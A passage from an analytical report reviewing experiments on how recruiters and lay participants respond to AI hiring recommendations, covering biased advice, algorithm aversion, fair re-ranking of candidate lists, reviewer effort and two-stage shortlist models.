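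The design also makes a slight preference look large. Three places cannot be split evenly between two groups, so the result depends on which of four similar candidates the participant leaves out. If a participant scored candidates out of 100 and gave White men an extra half point, with nothing else separating the four, they would leave out a non-White candidate every time. That half point would raise the probability of a mostly White set from 0.5 to 1.

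The share of places each group receives is easier to compare with other studies. If *p* is the probability of a mostly White set, White candidates get two of the three places with probability *p* and one place otherwise:

White share of places = (2*p* + (1 − *p*)) ÷ 3 = (1 + *p*) ÷ 3

This share can only vary between 33% and 67%. Severe bias towards White candidates raised it from 50% to 63% (14 percentage points before rounding), while the headline probability rose by 41 points. The advice was still very influential, since 63% is close to the maximum. The resulting parity ratio of 0.58 is well below the US threshold of 0.8.

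The recommendations probably had more influence because the candidates were equally qualified. When four CVs are about equally good, a recommendation may be the only reason to prefer one of them. Candidates for a real job usually differ in ways that a recruiter cares about, so the same recommendations would determine fewer choices.

### Bias tests and doubts about the advice

The experiment also tested a possible remedy by having some participants take an implicit association test before screening the CVs and others afterwards. The test is a timed sorting task that measures how readily a person links two ideas, in this case a racial group and high or low social status. Employers often use such tests in unconscious bias training.

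Taking the test first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. Preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13% for high-status jobs, and preference for Asian candidates fell by about 13% for low-status jobs. However, the statistical support is weak because none of the individual comparisons was significant, although the order of the tasks did change the overall effect of job status on choices (p = 0.006).

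Wilson and colleagues suggest that such tests can make people more resilient to biased AI, but their results do not establish this. They report no significant evidence that taking the test first reduced the influence of the recommendations themselves, and participants' scores did not help predict their choices. The test may simply have alerted people that the study was about race.

Participants who called the recommendations unimportant resisted some biases better than others. They changed their choices by only 4% on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, with White men recommended for high-status jobs and other men for low-status ones, but by 49% when severe bias ran against those stereotypes. People may recognise and resist a familiar bias but miss an equally large one they do not expect. This analysis was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

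### Professionals who ignored most of the advice

In the European experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, whose jobs involve such decisions (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Most of the researchers were from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

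The applicants were 528 real people from Italy and Germany. In early 2023, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, averaging 61, and played a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to repay. That summer, the professionals each saw 12 pairs of these applicants. HR professionals chose whom to hire for the adding task, and bankers chose whom to lend to. They could see each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and confidence. The professionals' pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed.

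About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third had a "fair" AI, which did not use gender or nationality to predict performance. The rest had a "generic" AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. Both AIs gave each applicant an overall grade and a grade for every characteristic they used. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

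Even when one applicant's overall grade was two levels higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI about equally often, although Gaudeul and colleagues had expected them to follow the fair one more. In the questionnaire afterwards, participants also did not rate the fair AI as fairer than the generic one.

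Ignoring the advice cost them money. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a fuller report on the experiment, compares the applicants whom HR professionals chose with those the AI had graded higher:

| AI available to HR professionals | Average sums completed by the people they chose | Average sums if they had followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
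| None | 59.1 | – |
| Fair | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic | 59.9 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better than chance, so ignoring the advice was a case of algorithm aversion. However, an HR professional who always followed the generic AI's advice would have earned only about 0.80 euros more. The table also shows a conflict between profit and fairness, since the AI that discriminated predicted better. Part of its advantage may be artificial, because the researchers trained and tested the models on the same 528 people.

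### A change in the gender balance

Although participants seldom followed the advice, it affected whom they chose. Without an AI, they tended to favour women. Gaudeul and colleagues report that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and reversed with the generic one. The generic AI also made participants less likely to choose Italians.

The fuller report makes a weaker claim in its detailed results, where it describes both AIs as reducing an existing bias against men across all participants. The clear reversal was among male participants, who favoured women when deciding alone and men with the generic AI. The generic AI had less effect on female participants. The evidence that biased advice moved choices towards men is therefore stronger than the evidence that it left women worse off than men overall.

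Before seeing any applicants, participants said which characteristics they considered important and which kind of person they favoured. They tended to prefer applicants from their own country, and the more strongly they said they preferred women or Italians, the more often they chose such applicants. This relationship was about as strong with either AI as without one. The effects of advice and personal preference seem to have added together, so a participant who already preferred men would agree with the generic AI more often without trusting it more.

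One worry is that a fair AI could help people discriminate more precisely. Gaudeul and colleagues give the example of a decider who hires a woman only if she seems at least two points better than the man. Suppose she is one point better. With an accurate AI, the decider would know this and would never hire her. Without it, the decider would have to guess, and would sometimes overestimate her lead and hire her. If this were common, personal preferences should have had a stronger effect when participants had the fair AI, but they did not. However, participants mostly ignored the AI's grades, so the experiment was not a strong test of the theory.

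### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 of the participants, and seven of them later joined group discussions. The interviewees generally liked using AI at work, especially for processing data. They trusted it less to guide decisions and least to judge personal qualities. Several doubted that it could assess an interview, which they considered the best way to learn what a CV leaves out.

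They also tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and expressed little willingness to challenge company guidelines. When asked about the AI's priorities, one interviewee replied, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Most did not know whether their company had an organised way to prevent discrimination, particularly by AI. Their deference to their employer matches what Fernandez Cruz heard from American recruiters, who often adapted their choices to what hiring managers wanted. A reviewer who thinks this way may override an AI when its recommendations are bad for business, but not when its bias is profitable.

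The interviewees wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They also wanted to learn how their decisions had turned out, because otherwise they could not tell whether the AI deserved their trust. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission team behind the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. This could help because people may not know how much advice affects them. In the experiment, participants who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely than others to have followed its recommendations.

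The interviews are better evidence of how professionals justify decisions than of how they make them. The 13 interviewees were volunteers who knew the researchers were interested in AI, and the group discussions were only in Italian.

### How a little influence changes a group's share

How often people agree with an AI is a different measure from how much the AI changes a group's share. Someone who tosses a coin between two applicants will agree with an AI half the time without being influenced by it. If this person follows the AI in 10% of choices and tosses the coin for the rest, agreement rises to 55%, the figure in the European experiment. By this calculation, the advice did not affect about nine in ten of the professionals' choices.

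The remaining tenth can still change the result, because independent choices do not cancel out a consistent bias. If *w* is the proportion of choices that the advice decides, then:

women's share = (1 − *w*) × (women's share without advice) + *w* × (women's share of recommendations)

The table applies this to 1,000 pairs, each with one woman and one man. People who decide alone choose the woman in half of the pairs, and the AI recommends the man in 700.

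| Choices decided by the advice | Agreement with the AI | Women chosen | Men chosen | Parity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 500 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 55% | 480 | 520 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 75% | 400 | 600 | 0.67 |
| 80% | 90% | 340 | 660 | 0.52 |

If the advice decides a tenth of choices, women lose 20 of their 500 places. That loss would cancel a preference for women of about two percentage points. An employer who saw that staff agreed with the software only 55% of the time might conclude that staff were judging candidates independently, and overlook the change in who was chosen.

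The formula does not explain why the professionals' lean towards women disappeared in the European experiment. A fair AI that decided a tenth of choices should have left most of that lean in place. The AI's display, which marked gender as irrelevant, may have reminded people to disregard it, but the same display did not remove German participants' bias against Italians. Some of the changes may also be noise, since the experiment compared different people in each group.

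The advice decided far more of the choices in the American experiment. Severely biased advice raised the probability of a mostly White set from 0.49 to 0.90, and to do so it must have decided about 80% of choices. Biased advice shifted a group's share in both experiments, but people gave it much more weight in the American one.

Several differences in design could explain the gap. The American participants chose among equally qualified candidates under a time limit, and the researchers told them that the study was about efficiency and whether AI recommendations resembled people's. The European participants compared applicants who differed visibly in education, income and other respects. They had also just stated their own preferences, and the researchers had warned some of them that the AI could discriminate. These differences gave the Europeans more reason to rely on their own judgement.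 Professional experience may also have contributed, but neither experiment compared professionals with lay people on the same task, so its effect is unknown.

### Noticing a bias and correcting it

In a third experiment, participants could change the algorithm's scores, which gave them a better chance to correct it. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, asked 260 German speakers to review applicants for jobs as an AI manager and a software developer. Most participants were students or employees with no HR experience.

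For each job, participants saw eight men with their photos, names, ages, qualifications and a score out of 100. The eight included pairs of a German and a Turkish applicant with equivalent qualifications. Half of the participants saw nearly equal scores within each pair, while the other half saw scores about 10 points lower for the Turkish applicant. After adjusting the scores, participants saw two finalists, supposedly chosen by the algorithm. In the biased version, the finalists never included a Turkish applicant.

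Participants who saw the biased scores changed them about 25% more than those who saw the unbiased ones. The changes generally countered the bias, with lower scores for Germans and slightly higher ones for Turkish applicants. Averaging the published changes across the matched pairs gives a rough estimate that participants closed about 6 points of the 10-point gap. In the unbiased version, they also moved scores in the Turkish applicants' favour, by just under 2 points. After review, the bias therefore still left Turkish applicants about 6 points worse off, relative to Germans, than in the unbiased version.

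When asked, only 41% of those who saw the biased scores said that the algorithm had favoured Germans. Of those who saw the unbiased scores, 12% said the same, which suggests that some of the 41% were guessing. The matched applicants had almost identical qualifications and appeared on the same page, so a bias like this would probably be harder to spot in ordinary work.

People who changed the scores more were no more likely to report a bias. They may have corrected individual scores that looked wrong without seeing the pattern, as Jobindex's recruiters may have. Across both versions, most people who disliked the finalists asked for something other than applicants from different backgrounds. Their most common request was for more experience.

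Participants with more negative feelings about Turkish people were less likely to notice the bias, although these feelings explained only about 5% of the variation. The result is limited evidence for selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm more readily when its advice matches one's stereotypes. If selective adherence is common, people who share an algorithm's bias are the least likely to correct it.

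Advice that favours minority candidates can also reduce their chances of being chosen. *Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management to mitigate bias* reports a hiring experiment in which participants without AI advice often chose candidates of a foreign race. Participants were less likely to choose such a candidate when an AI recommended him or her, which the paper attributes to algorithm aversion. This result conflicts with that of the American experiment, in which advice favouring non-White men strongly increased their share.

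### Why the Danish recruiters did better

Jobindex's recruiters contacted a more balanced group than their slates contained, even when they chose people from the slate. Based on the experiments, one would expect more of the skew to remain. Four differences between Jobindex and the experiments could explain this, though some have stronger evidence than others.

The difference in stakes is the least convincing explanation. Recruiters at Jobindex need candidates who will reply, while the experiments' participants had at most a few euros to gain. But the Swedish retailer's managers were also making real hiring decisions, and they made a proportionate list less diverse. The European interviews also suggest that more pressure to serve an employer would make some people less willing to challenge a bias.

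In all three experiments that tested biased advice, participants could tell which group a candidate belonged to, while Jobindex's search results hide gender. Hiding gender can explain why Jobindex's recruiters added little bias of their own but not, by itself, why their choices were more balanced than the slate.

Optional use matters because a recruiter who skips the slate gives it no weight. The experiments showed the advice next to every candidate, as some commercial platforms do with their scores. But the ability to skip the slate cannot explain why contacts were most balanced in the jobs where recruiters did check it.

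Free search is the best-supported explanation. Participants in the experiments had to choose from the people on the screen, so any influence from the advice directly affected the result. Recruiters who checked a Jobindex slate found most of their contacts elsewhere, so even if they had used the slate uncritically, only part of its skew would have carried over to the people they contacted.

The form of the advice may be relevant to the better balance among the people recruiters took from the slate itself, which free search does not explain. The American experiment marked only some candidates as recommended, so following the advice meant favouring one group within the set. Everyone on a Jobindex slate is recommended, and recruiters had 100 people to choose from for only about six places. They could therefore accept the slate as a whole and still use their own judgement, or the ranking, to decide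 whom to contact.

These differences make the experiments more relevant to screening, where an employer reviews a fixed set of applications, than to sourcing.

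## Experiments that change the list or the reviewer's effort

An employer cannot easily change recruiters' preferences, but it can change who is on the list and how carefully recruiters look at it. In the American experiment with biased recommendations, participants' choices reproduced most of the bias. If people generally follow a list this closely, a more balanced list should lead to more balanced choices. Most of the experiments on these two changes predate current AI models, though some tested only human behaviour and used no working model.

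### How LinkedIn makes its lists representative

LinkedIn adjusts the gender balance of the results in LinkedIn Recruiter, the tool most of Fernandez Cruz's interviewees used. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the method:

1. A recruiter enters search criteria, and the system finds every member who meets them.
2. The system infers the members' gender and counts the women and men. Their shares become the target for the list.
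3. A model scores each member on the likelihood of a successful hire.
4. The system fills the list from the top, one place at a time. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining member. Otherwise it goes to the highest scorer from any group still below its maximum.
5. A second model rescores the best candidates, and the system repeats the process before showing the list.

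A group's minimum at any place is its target share multiplied by the number of places up to and including that one, rounded down. Its maximum is the same product rounded up. Suppose women are 40% of the members who match a search, but men have all the highest scores. The first two places go to men. At the third place, the women's minimum is 1 (0.4 × 3 = 1.2, rounded down), so the highest-scoring woman takes it. Women also get the fifth, eighth and tenth places, which gives them four of the first ten.

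With four or more groups, this method can fail because two groups may be due the same place on the list. An employer who wanted to balance gender and ethnicity together could run into this problem. Geyik and colleagues also describe a slightly more complex method that always meets the minimums.

LinkedIn tested the re-ranking for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of users, half of whom it randomly assigned to see re-ranked lists. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The more under-represented gender in a search had on average about 23% less than its target share of the top 100 places before re-ranking, and about 1% less afterwards. The numbers of messages that recruiters sent and that candidates accepted did not change significantly, and LinkedIn extended the re-ranking to all users.

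Geyik and colleagues report only the total number of messages, not how many went to women. If recruiters sent 1,000 messages with each kind of list, the number sent to women could have risen from 350 to 400 or stayed at 350. The test therefore shows that re-ranking did not discourage recruiters from sending messages, but not whether it changed whom they contacted.

The target also depends on the recruiter's search. If a filter for management experience removes many of the women, the target falls. The list can then represent the remaining people perfectly and still have a much smaller share of women than the site as a whole.

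### Balanced lists in 14 professions

*What You See Is What You Get?* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people's choices follow the gender makeup of a list. The researchers recruited more than 4,900 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site. Each participant saw eight fictional candidates for one of 14 professions and ranked the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers wrote profiles of similar quality and randomly gave each one a woman's or a man's name. For each profession, 100 people saw a list with two women, 100 saw four women and 100 saw six.

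Someone who ignores gender will on average choose two women and two men from a balanced list. In ten professions, the choices did not differ significantly from this pattern. The table shows three of these professions and the four exceptions, with parity ratios calculated from the published counts.

| Profession | Women in the profession | Women among those chosen from a balanced list | Parity ratio | Significant difference from gender-blind choice |
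|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 3.5% | 50% | 0.98 | No |
| Orthopaedic surgeon | 5.3% | 47% | 0.89 | No |
| Software engineer | 19% | 53% | 1.11 | No |
| Urologist | 8.7% | 47% | 0.90 | Yes |
| Dermatologist | 49% | 45% | 0.82 | Yes |
| Obstetrician-gynaecologist | 57% | 60% | 1.52 | Yes |
| Nanny | 94% | 58% | 1.37 | Yes |

For seven professions, including plumbers and software engineers, participants chose women roughly in proportion to their share of the list, whether it had two, four or six women. Raising the number of women from two to four should therefore roughly double their share of participants' recommendations. The low share of women in these professions did not make participants reluctant to choose them.

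Gender-balanced lists did not remove the preference for female gynaecologists and nannies, and neither did lists dominated by one gender. Female participants accounted for most of this preference. Participants as a whole chose slightly fewer women than expected as urologists and dermatologists, although the paper's text groups these professions with gynaecologists and nannies.

The urologists and orthopaedic surgeons had the same share of women, yet only the result for urologists is significant. Peng and colleagues tested how often people chose each possible number of women, and six people chose no female urologists when one or two people would be expected to. With 100 people per list, the experiment could also miss a gap of three or four percentage points.

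The preferences were not significant in participants' first choices alone. The smaller sample, 100 choices rather than 400, is a likelier reason than the one Peng and colleagues suggest, which is that people may become tired and less objective further down their ranking. Women's share of first choices for gynaecologists was 59%, almost the same as their share of all four choices.

No AI ranked the candidates, so better AI would not change these results. A bigger uncertainty is whether the results apply to recruiters, since someone recommending a gynaecologist to a friend may be thinking of the friend's comfort, which is not a recruiter's concern. The Swedish retailer's managers also received a proportionate list, and they made it less ethnically diverse.

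### Moving women up the ranking

Re-ranking can change the order of a list without changing who is on it. In *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) tested LinkedIn's re-ranking method with 1,079 American crowd workers acting as employers. The candidates came from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help with odd jobs. Each participant saw a list of seven men and three women for each of three jobs, and chose four people from each list in order of preference.

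Some participants saw TaskRabbit's own order, which put most of the women in the bottom half. Others saw a random order, or a "fair" order that put women second, fourth and sixth. LinkedIn's published rule would have put them third, fifth and eighth, so the experiment tested a somewhat stronger adjustment.

| Job | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit's order | Random | Fair | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit's order | Random | Fair |
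|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10% | 22% | 28% | 23% | 27% | 29% |
| Event staffing | 16% | 22% | 29% | 30% | 31% | 32% |
| Shopping | 21% | 25% | 28% | 29% | 31% | 33% |

The fair order raised women's share of first choices by 7 to 17 percentage points, but their share of all four choices by only 3 to 5. For moving jobs, the parity ratio for all four choices rose from 0.71 to 0.93. A random order achieved most of that gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from no longer putting women near the bottom of the list.

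The effect also depended on how the women's records compared with the men's. In one set, the women's records were similar to the men's but TaskRabbit had ranked them last. The fair order raised their share of choices for moving jobs from 12% to 22%. In another set, the women had completed far fewer tasks than most of the men, and their share rose only from 17% to 18%. When the women had the better records, participants already chose them often, and re-ranking made little consistent difference.

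Sühr and colleagues also showed other participants the same profiles with the genders swapped, making three men and seven women. Under TaskRabbit's order, the minority candidates received 26% of the choices for moving jobs when they were men and 23% when they were women. For the other two jobs, they received a larger share when they were women. Re-ranking raised the minority's share whichever gender it was, so it did not remove these preferences.

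In a sample of longer written explanations, about 12% of participants said they had aimed for gender parity, and some described favouring one gender for one job and making up for it in another. Employers who balance their choices this way might offset part of a re-ranking's effect.

The benefit of re-ranking depends on how skewed the original ranking was, so a better model would leave less to correct. Reviewers' tendency to choose from the top of the list may matter more in real searches, because participants could see all ten candidates on one page, while a Jobindex slate has 100.

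At Jobindex, a balanced slate would probably help less than these experiments suggest, since only about a quarter of the contacts in checked jobs came from the slate. If recruiters had contacted women and men from the slate at parity, and their later searches had stayed the same, the overall ratio would have risen from 0.854 to about 0.91, closing roughly a third of the remaining gap. The effect could be larger in screening, where every candidate comes from the list, but a balanced shortlist can fail to change who is hired even when managers are unbiased.

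### Why one model passed on more bias than another

An employer also chooses which model recommends candidates. *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring* (Peng, Nushi and colleagues, 2022) compared models using 9,600 real online biographies. Crowd workers saw eight biographies at a time and had to pick the four people who worked in a given occupation. The other four worked in a similar one, such as physicians when the task was to find surgeons. Each occupation had equal numbers of women and men.

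Some participants worked without recommendations. Others saw recommendations from a neural network, from a simpler "bag-of-words" model that uses which words appear but not their order, or from a random process. The screen looked the same each time and did not show what had produced the recommendations.

Participants working without a model found 52% to 61% of the right people, when guessing would have found 50%. They found 61% to 70% with the neural network and 66% to 75% with the simpler model. Both models did better without participants, finding 78% to 89%.

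The next table shows the gender gap for three of the six occupations. A gap of +9 means that participants or the model correctly identified women 9 percentage points more often than men, and an asterisk marks a significant gap.

| Advice | Paralegals: model alone | Paralegals: people with advice | Surgeons: model alone | Surgeons: people with advice | Teachers: model alone | Teachers: people with advice |
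|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | +9* | – | −6 | – | +10* |
| Random | +3 | +7 | −4 | −13* | −3 | +3 |
| Neural network | +11* | +3 | −7* | −3 | +3 | +2 |
| Bag of words | +23* | +15* | −16* | −16* | +4 | +7 |

People who saw the simpler model's advice took on much of its bias. With the neural network's advice, they showed no significant gap in any occupation, even though the network had significant gaps for paralegals, surgeons and physicians. The paper's text describes the network as unbiased, which does not match its table.

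Participants also accepted the simpler model's mistakes more often. When it was wrong, they agreed with it 70% to 81% of the time, compared with 50% to 66% for the neural network and 56% to 67% for random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that the simpler model's choices made more intuitive sense, perhaps because the model relied on obvious words in the biographies, but they did not test this explanation.

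The evidence that the neural network reduced human bias is weaker than the paper implies. The paper compares women with men under each kind of advice, but does not test whether the gap differed between kinds of advice. With random advice, which cannot systematically favour anyone, the surgeon gap changed from −6 to −13. The paralegal gap fell from +9 to +3, a change of about the same size, so it could also be due to chance.

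These figures are specific to two models from 2019, and a current language model could have different biases. Wilson and colleagues' later experiment, which used biases copied from newer language models, supports the broader finding that people can pass on a model's bias. Two models with similar accuracy can affect people's choices differently, so an employer needs to test a model together with the people who will use it.

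### Better AI and less careful recruiters

A second kind of experiment changes the reviewer's effort. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software job that required strong maths skills. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so he knew which candidates were above the required level. Recruiters decided whether to interview each candidate, based only on maths ability, and earned a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

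Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their AI was. They judged four applications alone and eight with the AI, learning after each whether they had been right. The main results come from the remaining 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

He measured effort with software that counted the seconds recruiters spent on each application and the clicks they made to open its sections. He measured accuracy by whether each decision was right, and also by a score from 1 to 10 that combined correctness with the recruiter's confidence.

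Recruiters with the 75% AI spent longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, and followed the advice less often. They were also more accurate, although the difference was significant only on the 10-point score. Both groups did better than recruiters without AI. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes a passage from the book *Co-Intelligence* in which Ethan Mollick wrongly states that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none.

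Dell'Acqua explains the result with a mathematical model in which checking takes effort but always reveals the right answer. Recruiters check only when the AI's advice leaves enough doubt:

check if the AI's chance of being wrong > the cost of checking

Suppose checking is worth the effort only if the chance of a mistake is above 10%. If an AI's recommendation has a 75% chance of being right, the recruiter checks it and gets the right answer. If a better AI's recommendation has a 92% chance of being right, the recruiter accepts it without checking, and 8 in 100 such decisions are wrong. The better AI has made the joint decisions worse, even though the recruiter has behaved sensibly given the effort of checking.

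Real recruiters who check carefully still make mistakes, which weakens this effect. If an AI is much more accurate than they are, accepting its advice will usually give better results than checking it. In the experiment, the recruiters who were given perfect predictions were the most accurate, even though they sometimes overruled those predictions.

More experienced recruiters drove the results. They were more likely to rely on their own judgement, so they did better than less experienced recruiters with the 75% AI and worse with the 85% AI and the perfect predictions.

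People tend to save effort, but how much harm this does depends on the model. As models improve, recruiters have less reason to check and there are fewer mistakes to catch. Fairness could still suffer if the remaining mistakes mostly affect one group. For example, an AI could be right about 95% of candidates overall, while women make up four-fifths of the suitable people it rejects. A recruiter who checks little would rarely see an error, and would be even less likely to notice the pattern.

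Dell'Acqua did not measure fairness, so his results do not show that a worse AI would make hiring more balanced. Extra effort could help if haste increases discrimination, as the Swiss data suggest. But it could also give recruiters more opportunity to apply their own preferences. In a newer trial by Aka and colleagues, recruiters chose better candidates when they saw an AI's interview reports, but the trial did not vary the AI's accuracy. The HBS AI Institute has since asked whether AI agents that complete whole tasks will make people even less attentive, but it does not report a new test.

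### What recruiters trust and what they follow

In *Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?*, Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux (2022) found that recruiters who distrust algorithms do not necessarily check an algorithm's advice carefully. In their experiment, 694 French professionals involved in hiring compared two fictional CVs for a job as an HR manager. One CV was clearly the better match. Participants saw either no recommendation or one that supposedly came from an algorithm or the head of a recruitment agency. The recommendation favoured the better candidate for some participants and the worse one for others.

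Participants rated the human expert's advice as more trustworthy, by about 0.4 points on a nine-point scale. But the algorithm's bad advice influenced them more:

| Recommendation | Participants who ranked the worse candidate first |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Human expert recommends the worse candidate | 40% |
| Algorithm recommends the worse candidate | 55% |

Good advice from either source made little difference, but wrong advice from the algorithm did harm.

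This looks like automation bias, but Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux point out that participants may have assumed the algorithm had noticed something they had missed, which can be reasonable when the adviser is good. Even without advice, over a third of participants preferred the worse candidate, so the choice was not obvious to everyone.

The more experienced French participants were, if anything, more likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong, although the evidence is borderline (p = 0.053). Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters, by contrast, were more willing to depart from the AI's advice. They had practised with the AI and knew how often it was wrong, while 63% of the French participants had never used such a system.

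No algorithm assessed the CVs, so the finding is about people, not the quality of a model. Recruiters who use AI every day may react differently now. The experiment shows that people can follow bad advice they claim not to trust. It doesn't show whether this harms one group more than another, because it measured only whether participants chose the better match and did not vary the candidates' gender or ethnicity. The practical lesson for employers is to measure what recruiters do with recommendations, since a survey of their trust could be misleading.

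### Remedies for careless review

To make reviewers more careful, employers could try warnings, training, explanations or a rule that reviewers form their own view first. The experiments provide much less evidence on these remedies than on the makeup of the list, and some experiments included a remedy but had no comparison group that could show its effect.

Wilson and colleagues' 2025 experiment is the most direct test of a form of bias training. In it, an implicit association test did not significantly reduce the influence of biased recommendations. Gaudeul and colleagues warned participants about the AI that used gender and nationality, but choices still shifted towards men. Because everyone who used this AI received the warning, the experiment cannot show whether the warning reduced the AI's influence.

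Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment also offered participants a simple explanation, the AIs' grades for each characteristic, but this did not lead them to rate the fair AI as fairer. Peng and colleagues' 2022 results suggest a further risk. If people followed the bag-of-words model because its choices made intuitive sense, a convincing explanation could make them accept more biased advice. Participants in their experiment saw no explanations, so this too needs testing.

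Dell'Acqua gave his recruiters a kind of training by telling them how accurate their AI was and letting them practise with feedback. Those with the 85% accurate AI still put in less effort than those with the 75% accurate AI. Accurate feedback may have contributed to this by confirming that the AI was usually right. Feedback on individual decisions would also do little for fairness, because a gap between groups shows up only across many candidates.

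The only change Dell'Acqua tested against an alternative in his experiment was giving recruiters the less accurate AI. This improved their accuracy, but its effect on fairness is unknown. Few employers would deliberately buy a worse system, and Dell'Acqua instead suggests designing AI to keep people engaged, paying them more for accuracy or making the work more interesting. Peng and colleagues propose that reviewers reflect on their decisions and justify them when there is a risk of bias. Neither experimental study tested these proposals.

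Having reviewers form a judgement before they see the advice is a plausible remedy for over-reliance, since they have to read the CV first. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux showed the recommendation alongside the CVs, and Dell'Acqua's recruiters could also see it while they decided, so neither experiment tested whether the order matters. A test would need to randomise when the advice appears and use advice with a known bias. Without a known bias, it could show that reviewers had become more accurate or more independent, but not fairer. More independence would help women only if the reviewers' own judgement was less biased against women than the advice.

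Hiding candidates' names has better support than any of these attempts to make reviewers more careful, because revealing names shifted ratings towards men in Avery and colleagues' experiment. Hiding names removes information the reviewer could misuse, so it does not rely on the reviewer noticing a bias or making extra effort. But it cannot restore candidates the algorithm has already left off the list.

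## From a balanced shortlist to the people hired

Few studies of hiring algorithms follow candidates through to hiring. Jobindex does not learn whom employers hire. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, reports that the agency's analysts search for candidates and send employers a shortlist, but the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens next.

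A more diverse shortlist does not always produce equally diverse hires. Arslan, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Behaviorally Designed Training Leads to More Diverse Hiring*, tested diversity training at a global telecommunications and engineering firm. The training increased the shortlisting of women and non-nationals, but the researchers report an increase in hiring only for non-nationals. Biased interviewers could cause a result like this, but arithmetic alone could also cause it when every interviewer is fair.

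### A model with two judges

In *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity*, Parasurama and Ipeirotis (2025) model hiring in two stages. Most applicants are men. An algorithm scores everyone and shortlists equal numbers of women and men, taking the highest scorers of each gender. A hiring manager then scores the people on the shortlist and hires those she rates highest, regardless of gender. The model balances the shortlist rather than the hires because US law prohibits hiring quotas.

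Each applicant has a score from the algorithm, a score from the manager, and a true quality that the company can measure only after hiring them. All three follow a bell curve, with the same average and spread for women and men. Each score predicts quality to some degree. The model's most important number is θ (theta), the correlation between the two scores. If θ is 0, the scores are unrelated, and if it is 1, the algorithm and the manager rank everyone identically.

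Suppose 300 women and 700 men apply, and the algorithm shortlists 100 of each. A woman needs to be in the top third of the women, while a man needs to be in the top seventh of the men. The bar is lower for women, so the women on the shortlist have lower algorithm scores on average, by about 0.49 standard deviations. The manager's scores reflect this gap only to the extent that she agrees with the algorithm:

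gap in the manager's scores = θ × gap in the algorithm's scores

The table shows whom she would hire, on average, if she had 40 places:

| Agreement between the scores (θ) | Gap in the manager's scores | Women hired | Men hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.43 | 0.21 | 17 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 | 13 | 27 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 12 | 28 |

If the scores are unrelated, the lower bar for women does not affect how the manager rates them, and they get half of the jobs. If the scores are identical, she hires the algorithm's 40 top-ranked applicants, 12 women and 28 men, who are the same people she would have hired without a balanced shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis prove that between these extremes, women's share of hires falls as θ rises.

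The balance disappears completely only if the manager is also selective. If she hired all 200 people on the shortlist, half of them would be women whatever the value of θ. *Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Constraints on Human Hiring Decisions*, an earlier version of the model, notes that the number of applicants matters too. With ten times as many applicants for the same 200 places, the gap in the algorithm's scores would shrink from 0.49 to 0.32, and the group hired would be closer to half women.

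### Losses that look like bias

At a θ of 0.43, a shortlisted woman is 0.74 times as likely to be hired as a shortlisted man. This ratio is below the American four-fifths threshold, even though the manager is unbiased and women do better over the whole process than they would without the balanced shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis warn that people who see such a drop may wrongly blame the manager and lose trust in the policy.

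The model does not explain every drop in a group's share after a shortlist. At the Swedish food retailer that Bursell and Roumbanis studied, applicants with non-European-sounding names had not faced a lower bar to reach the list, so the model predicts that unbiased managers would have kept their share the same. The managers reduced it, so something else must explain that drop. The model also predicts that LinkedIn's re-ranking, which matches each group's share of the people who fit a search, should be less prone to the drop it describes than a 50:50 shortlist, but the re-ranking doesn't try to raise women's share above that level.

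If managers are biased, balanced shortlists may have a different benefit. *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) models the Rooney Rule, which requires an employer to interview at least one candidate from an under-represented group. In the model, the person choosing undervalues that group. The rule can then increase both the group's share of hires and the quality of the people hired, because it brings in good candidates whom the bias would have kept out.

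Women can also lose out if the algorithm predicts the manager's opinion less well for them than for men. In the example with a θ of 0.43, the manager rates the women on the shortlist an average of 0.47 standard deviations above the average applicant, and the men 0.68 above. If θ were only 0.23 for women, their average rating would fall to 0.25. Lower agreement therefore helps women only if it applies to men as well. An employer could miss this problem if it only checks whether the algorithm predicts candidates' quality equally well for both genders.

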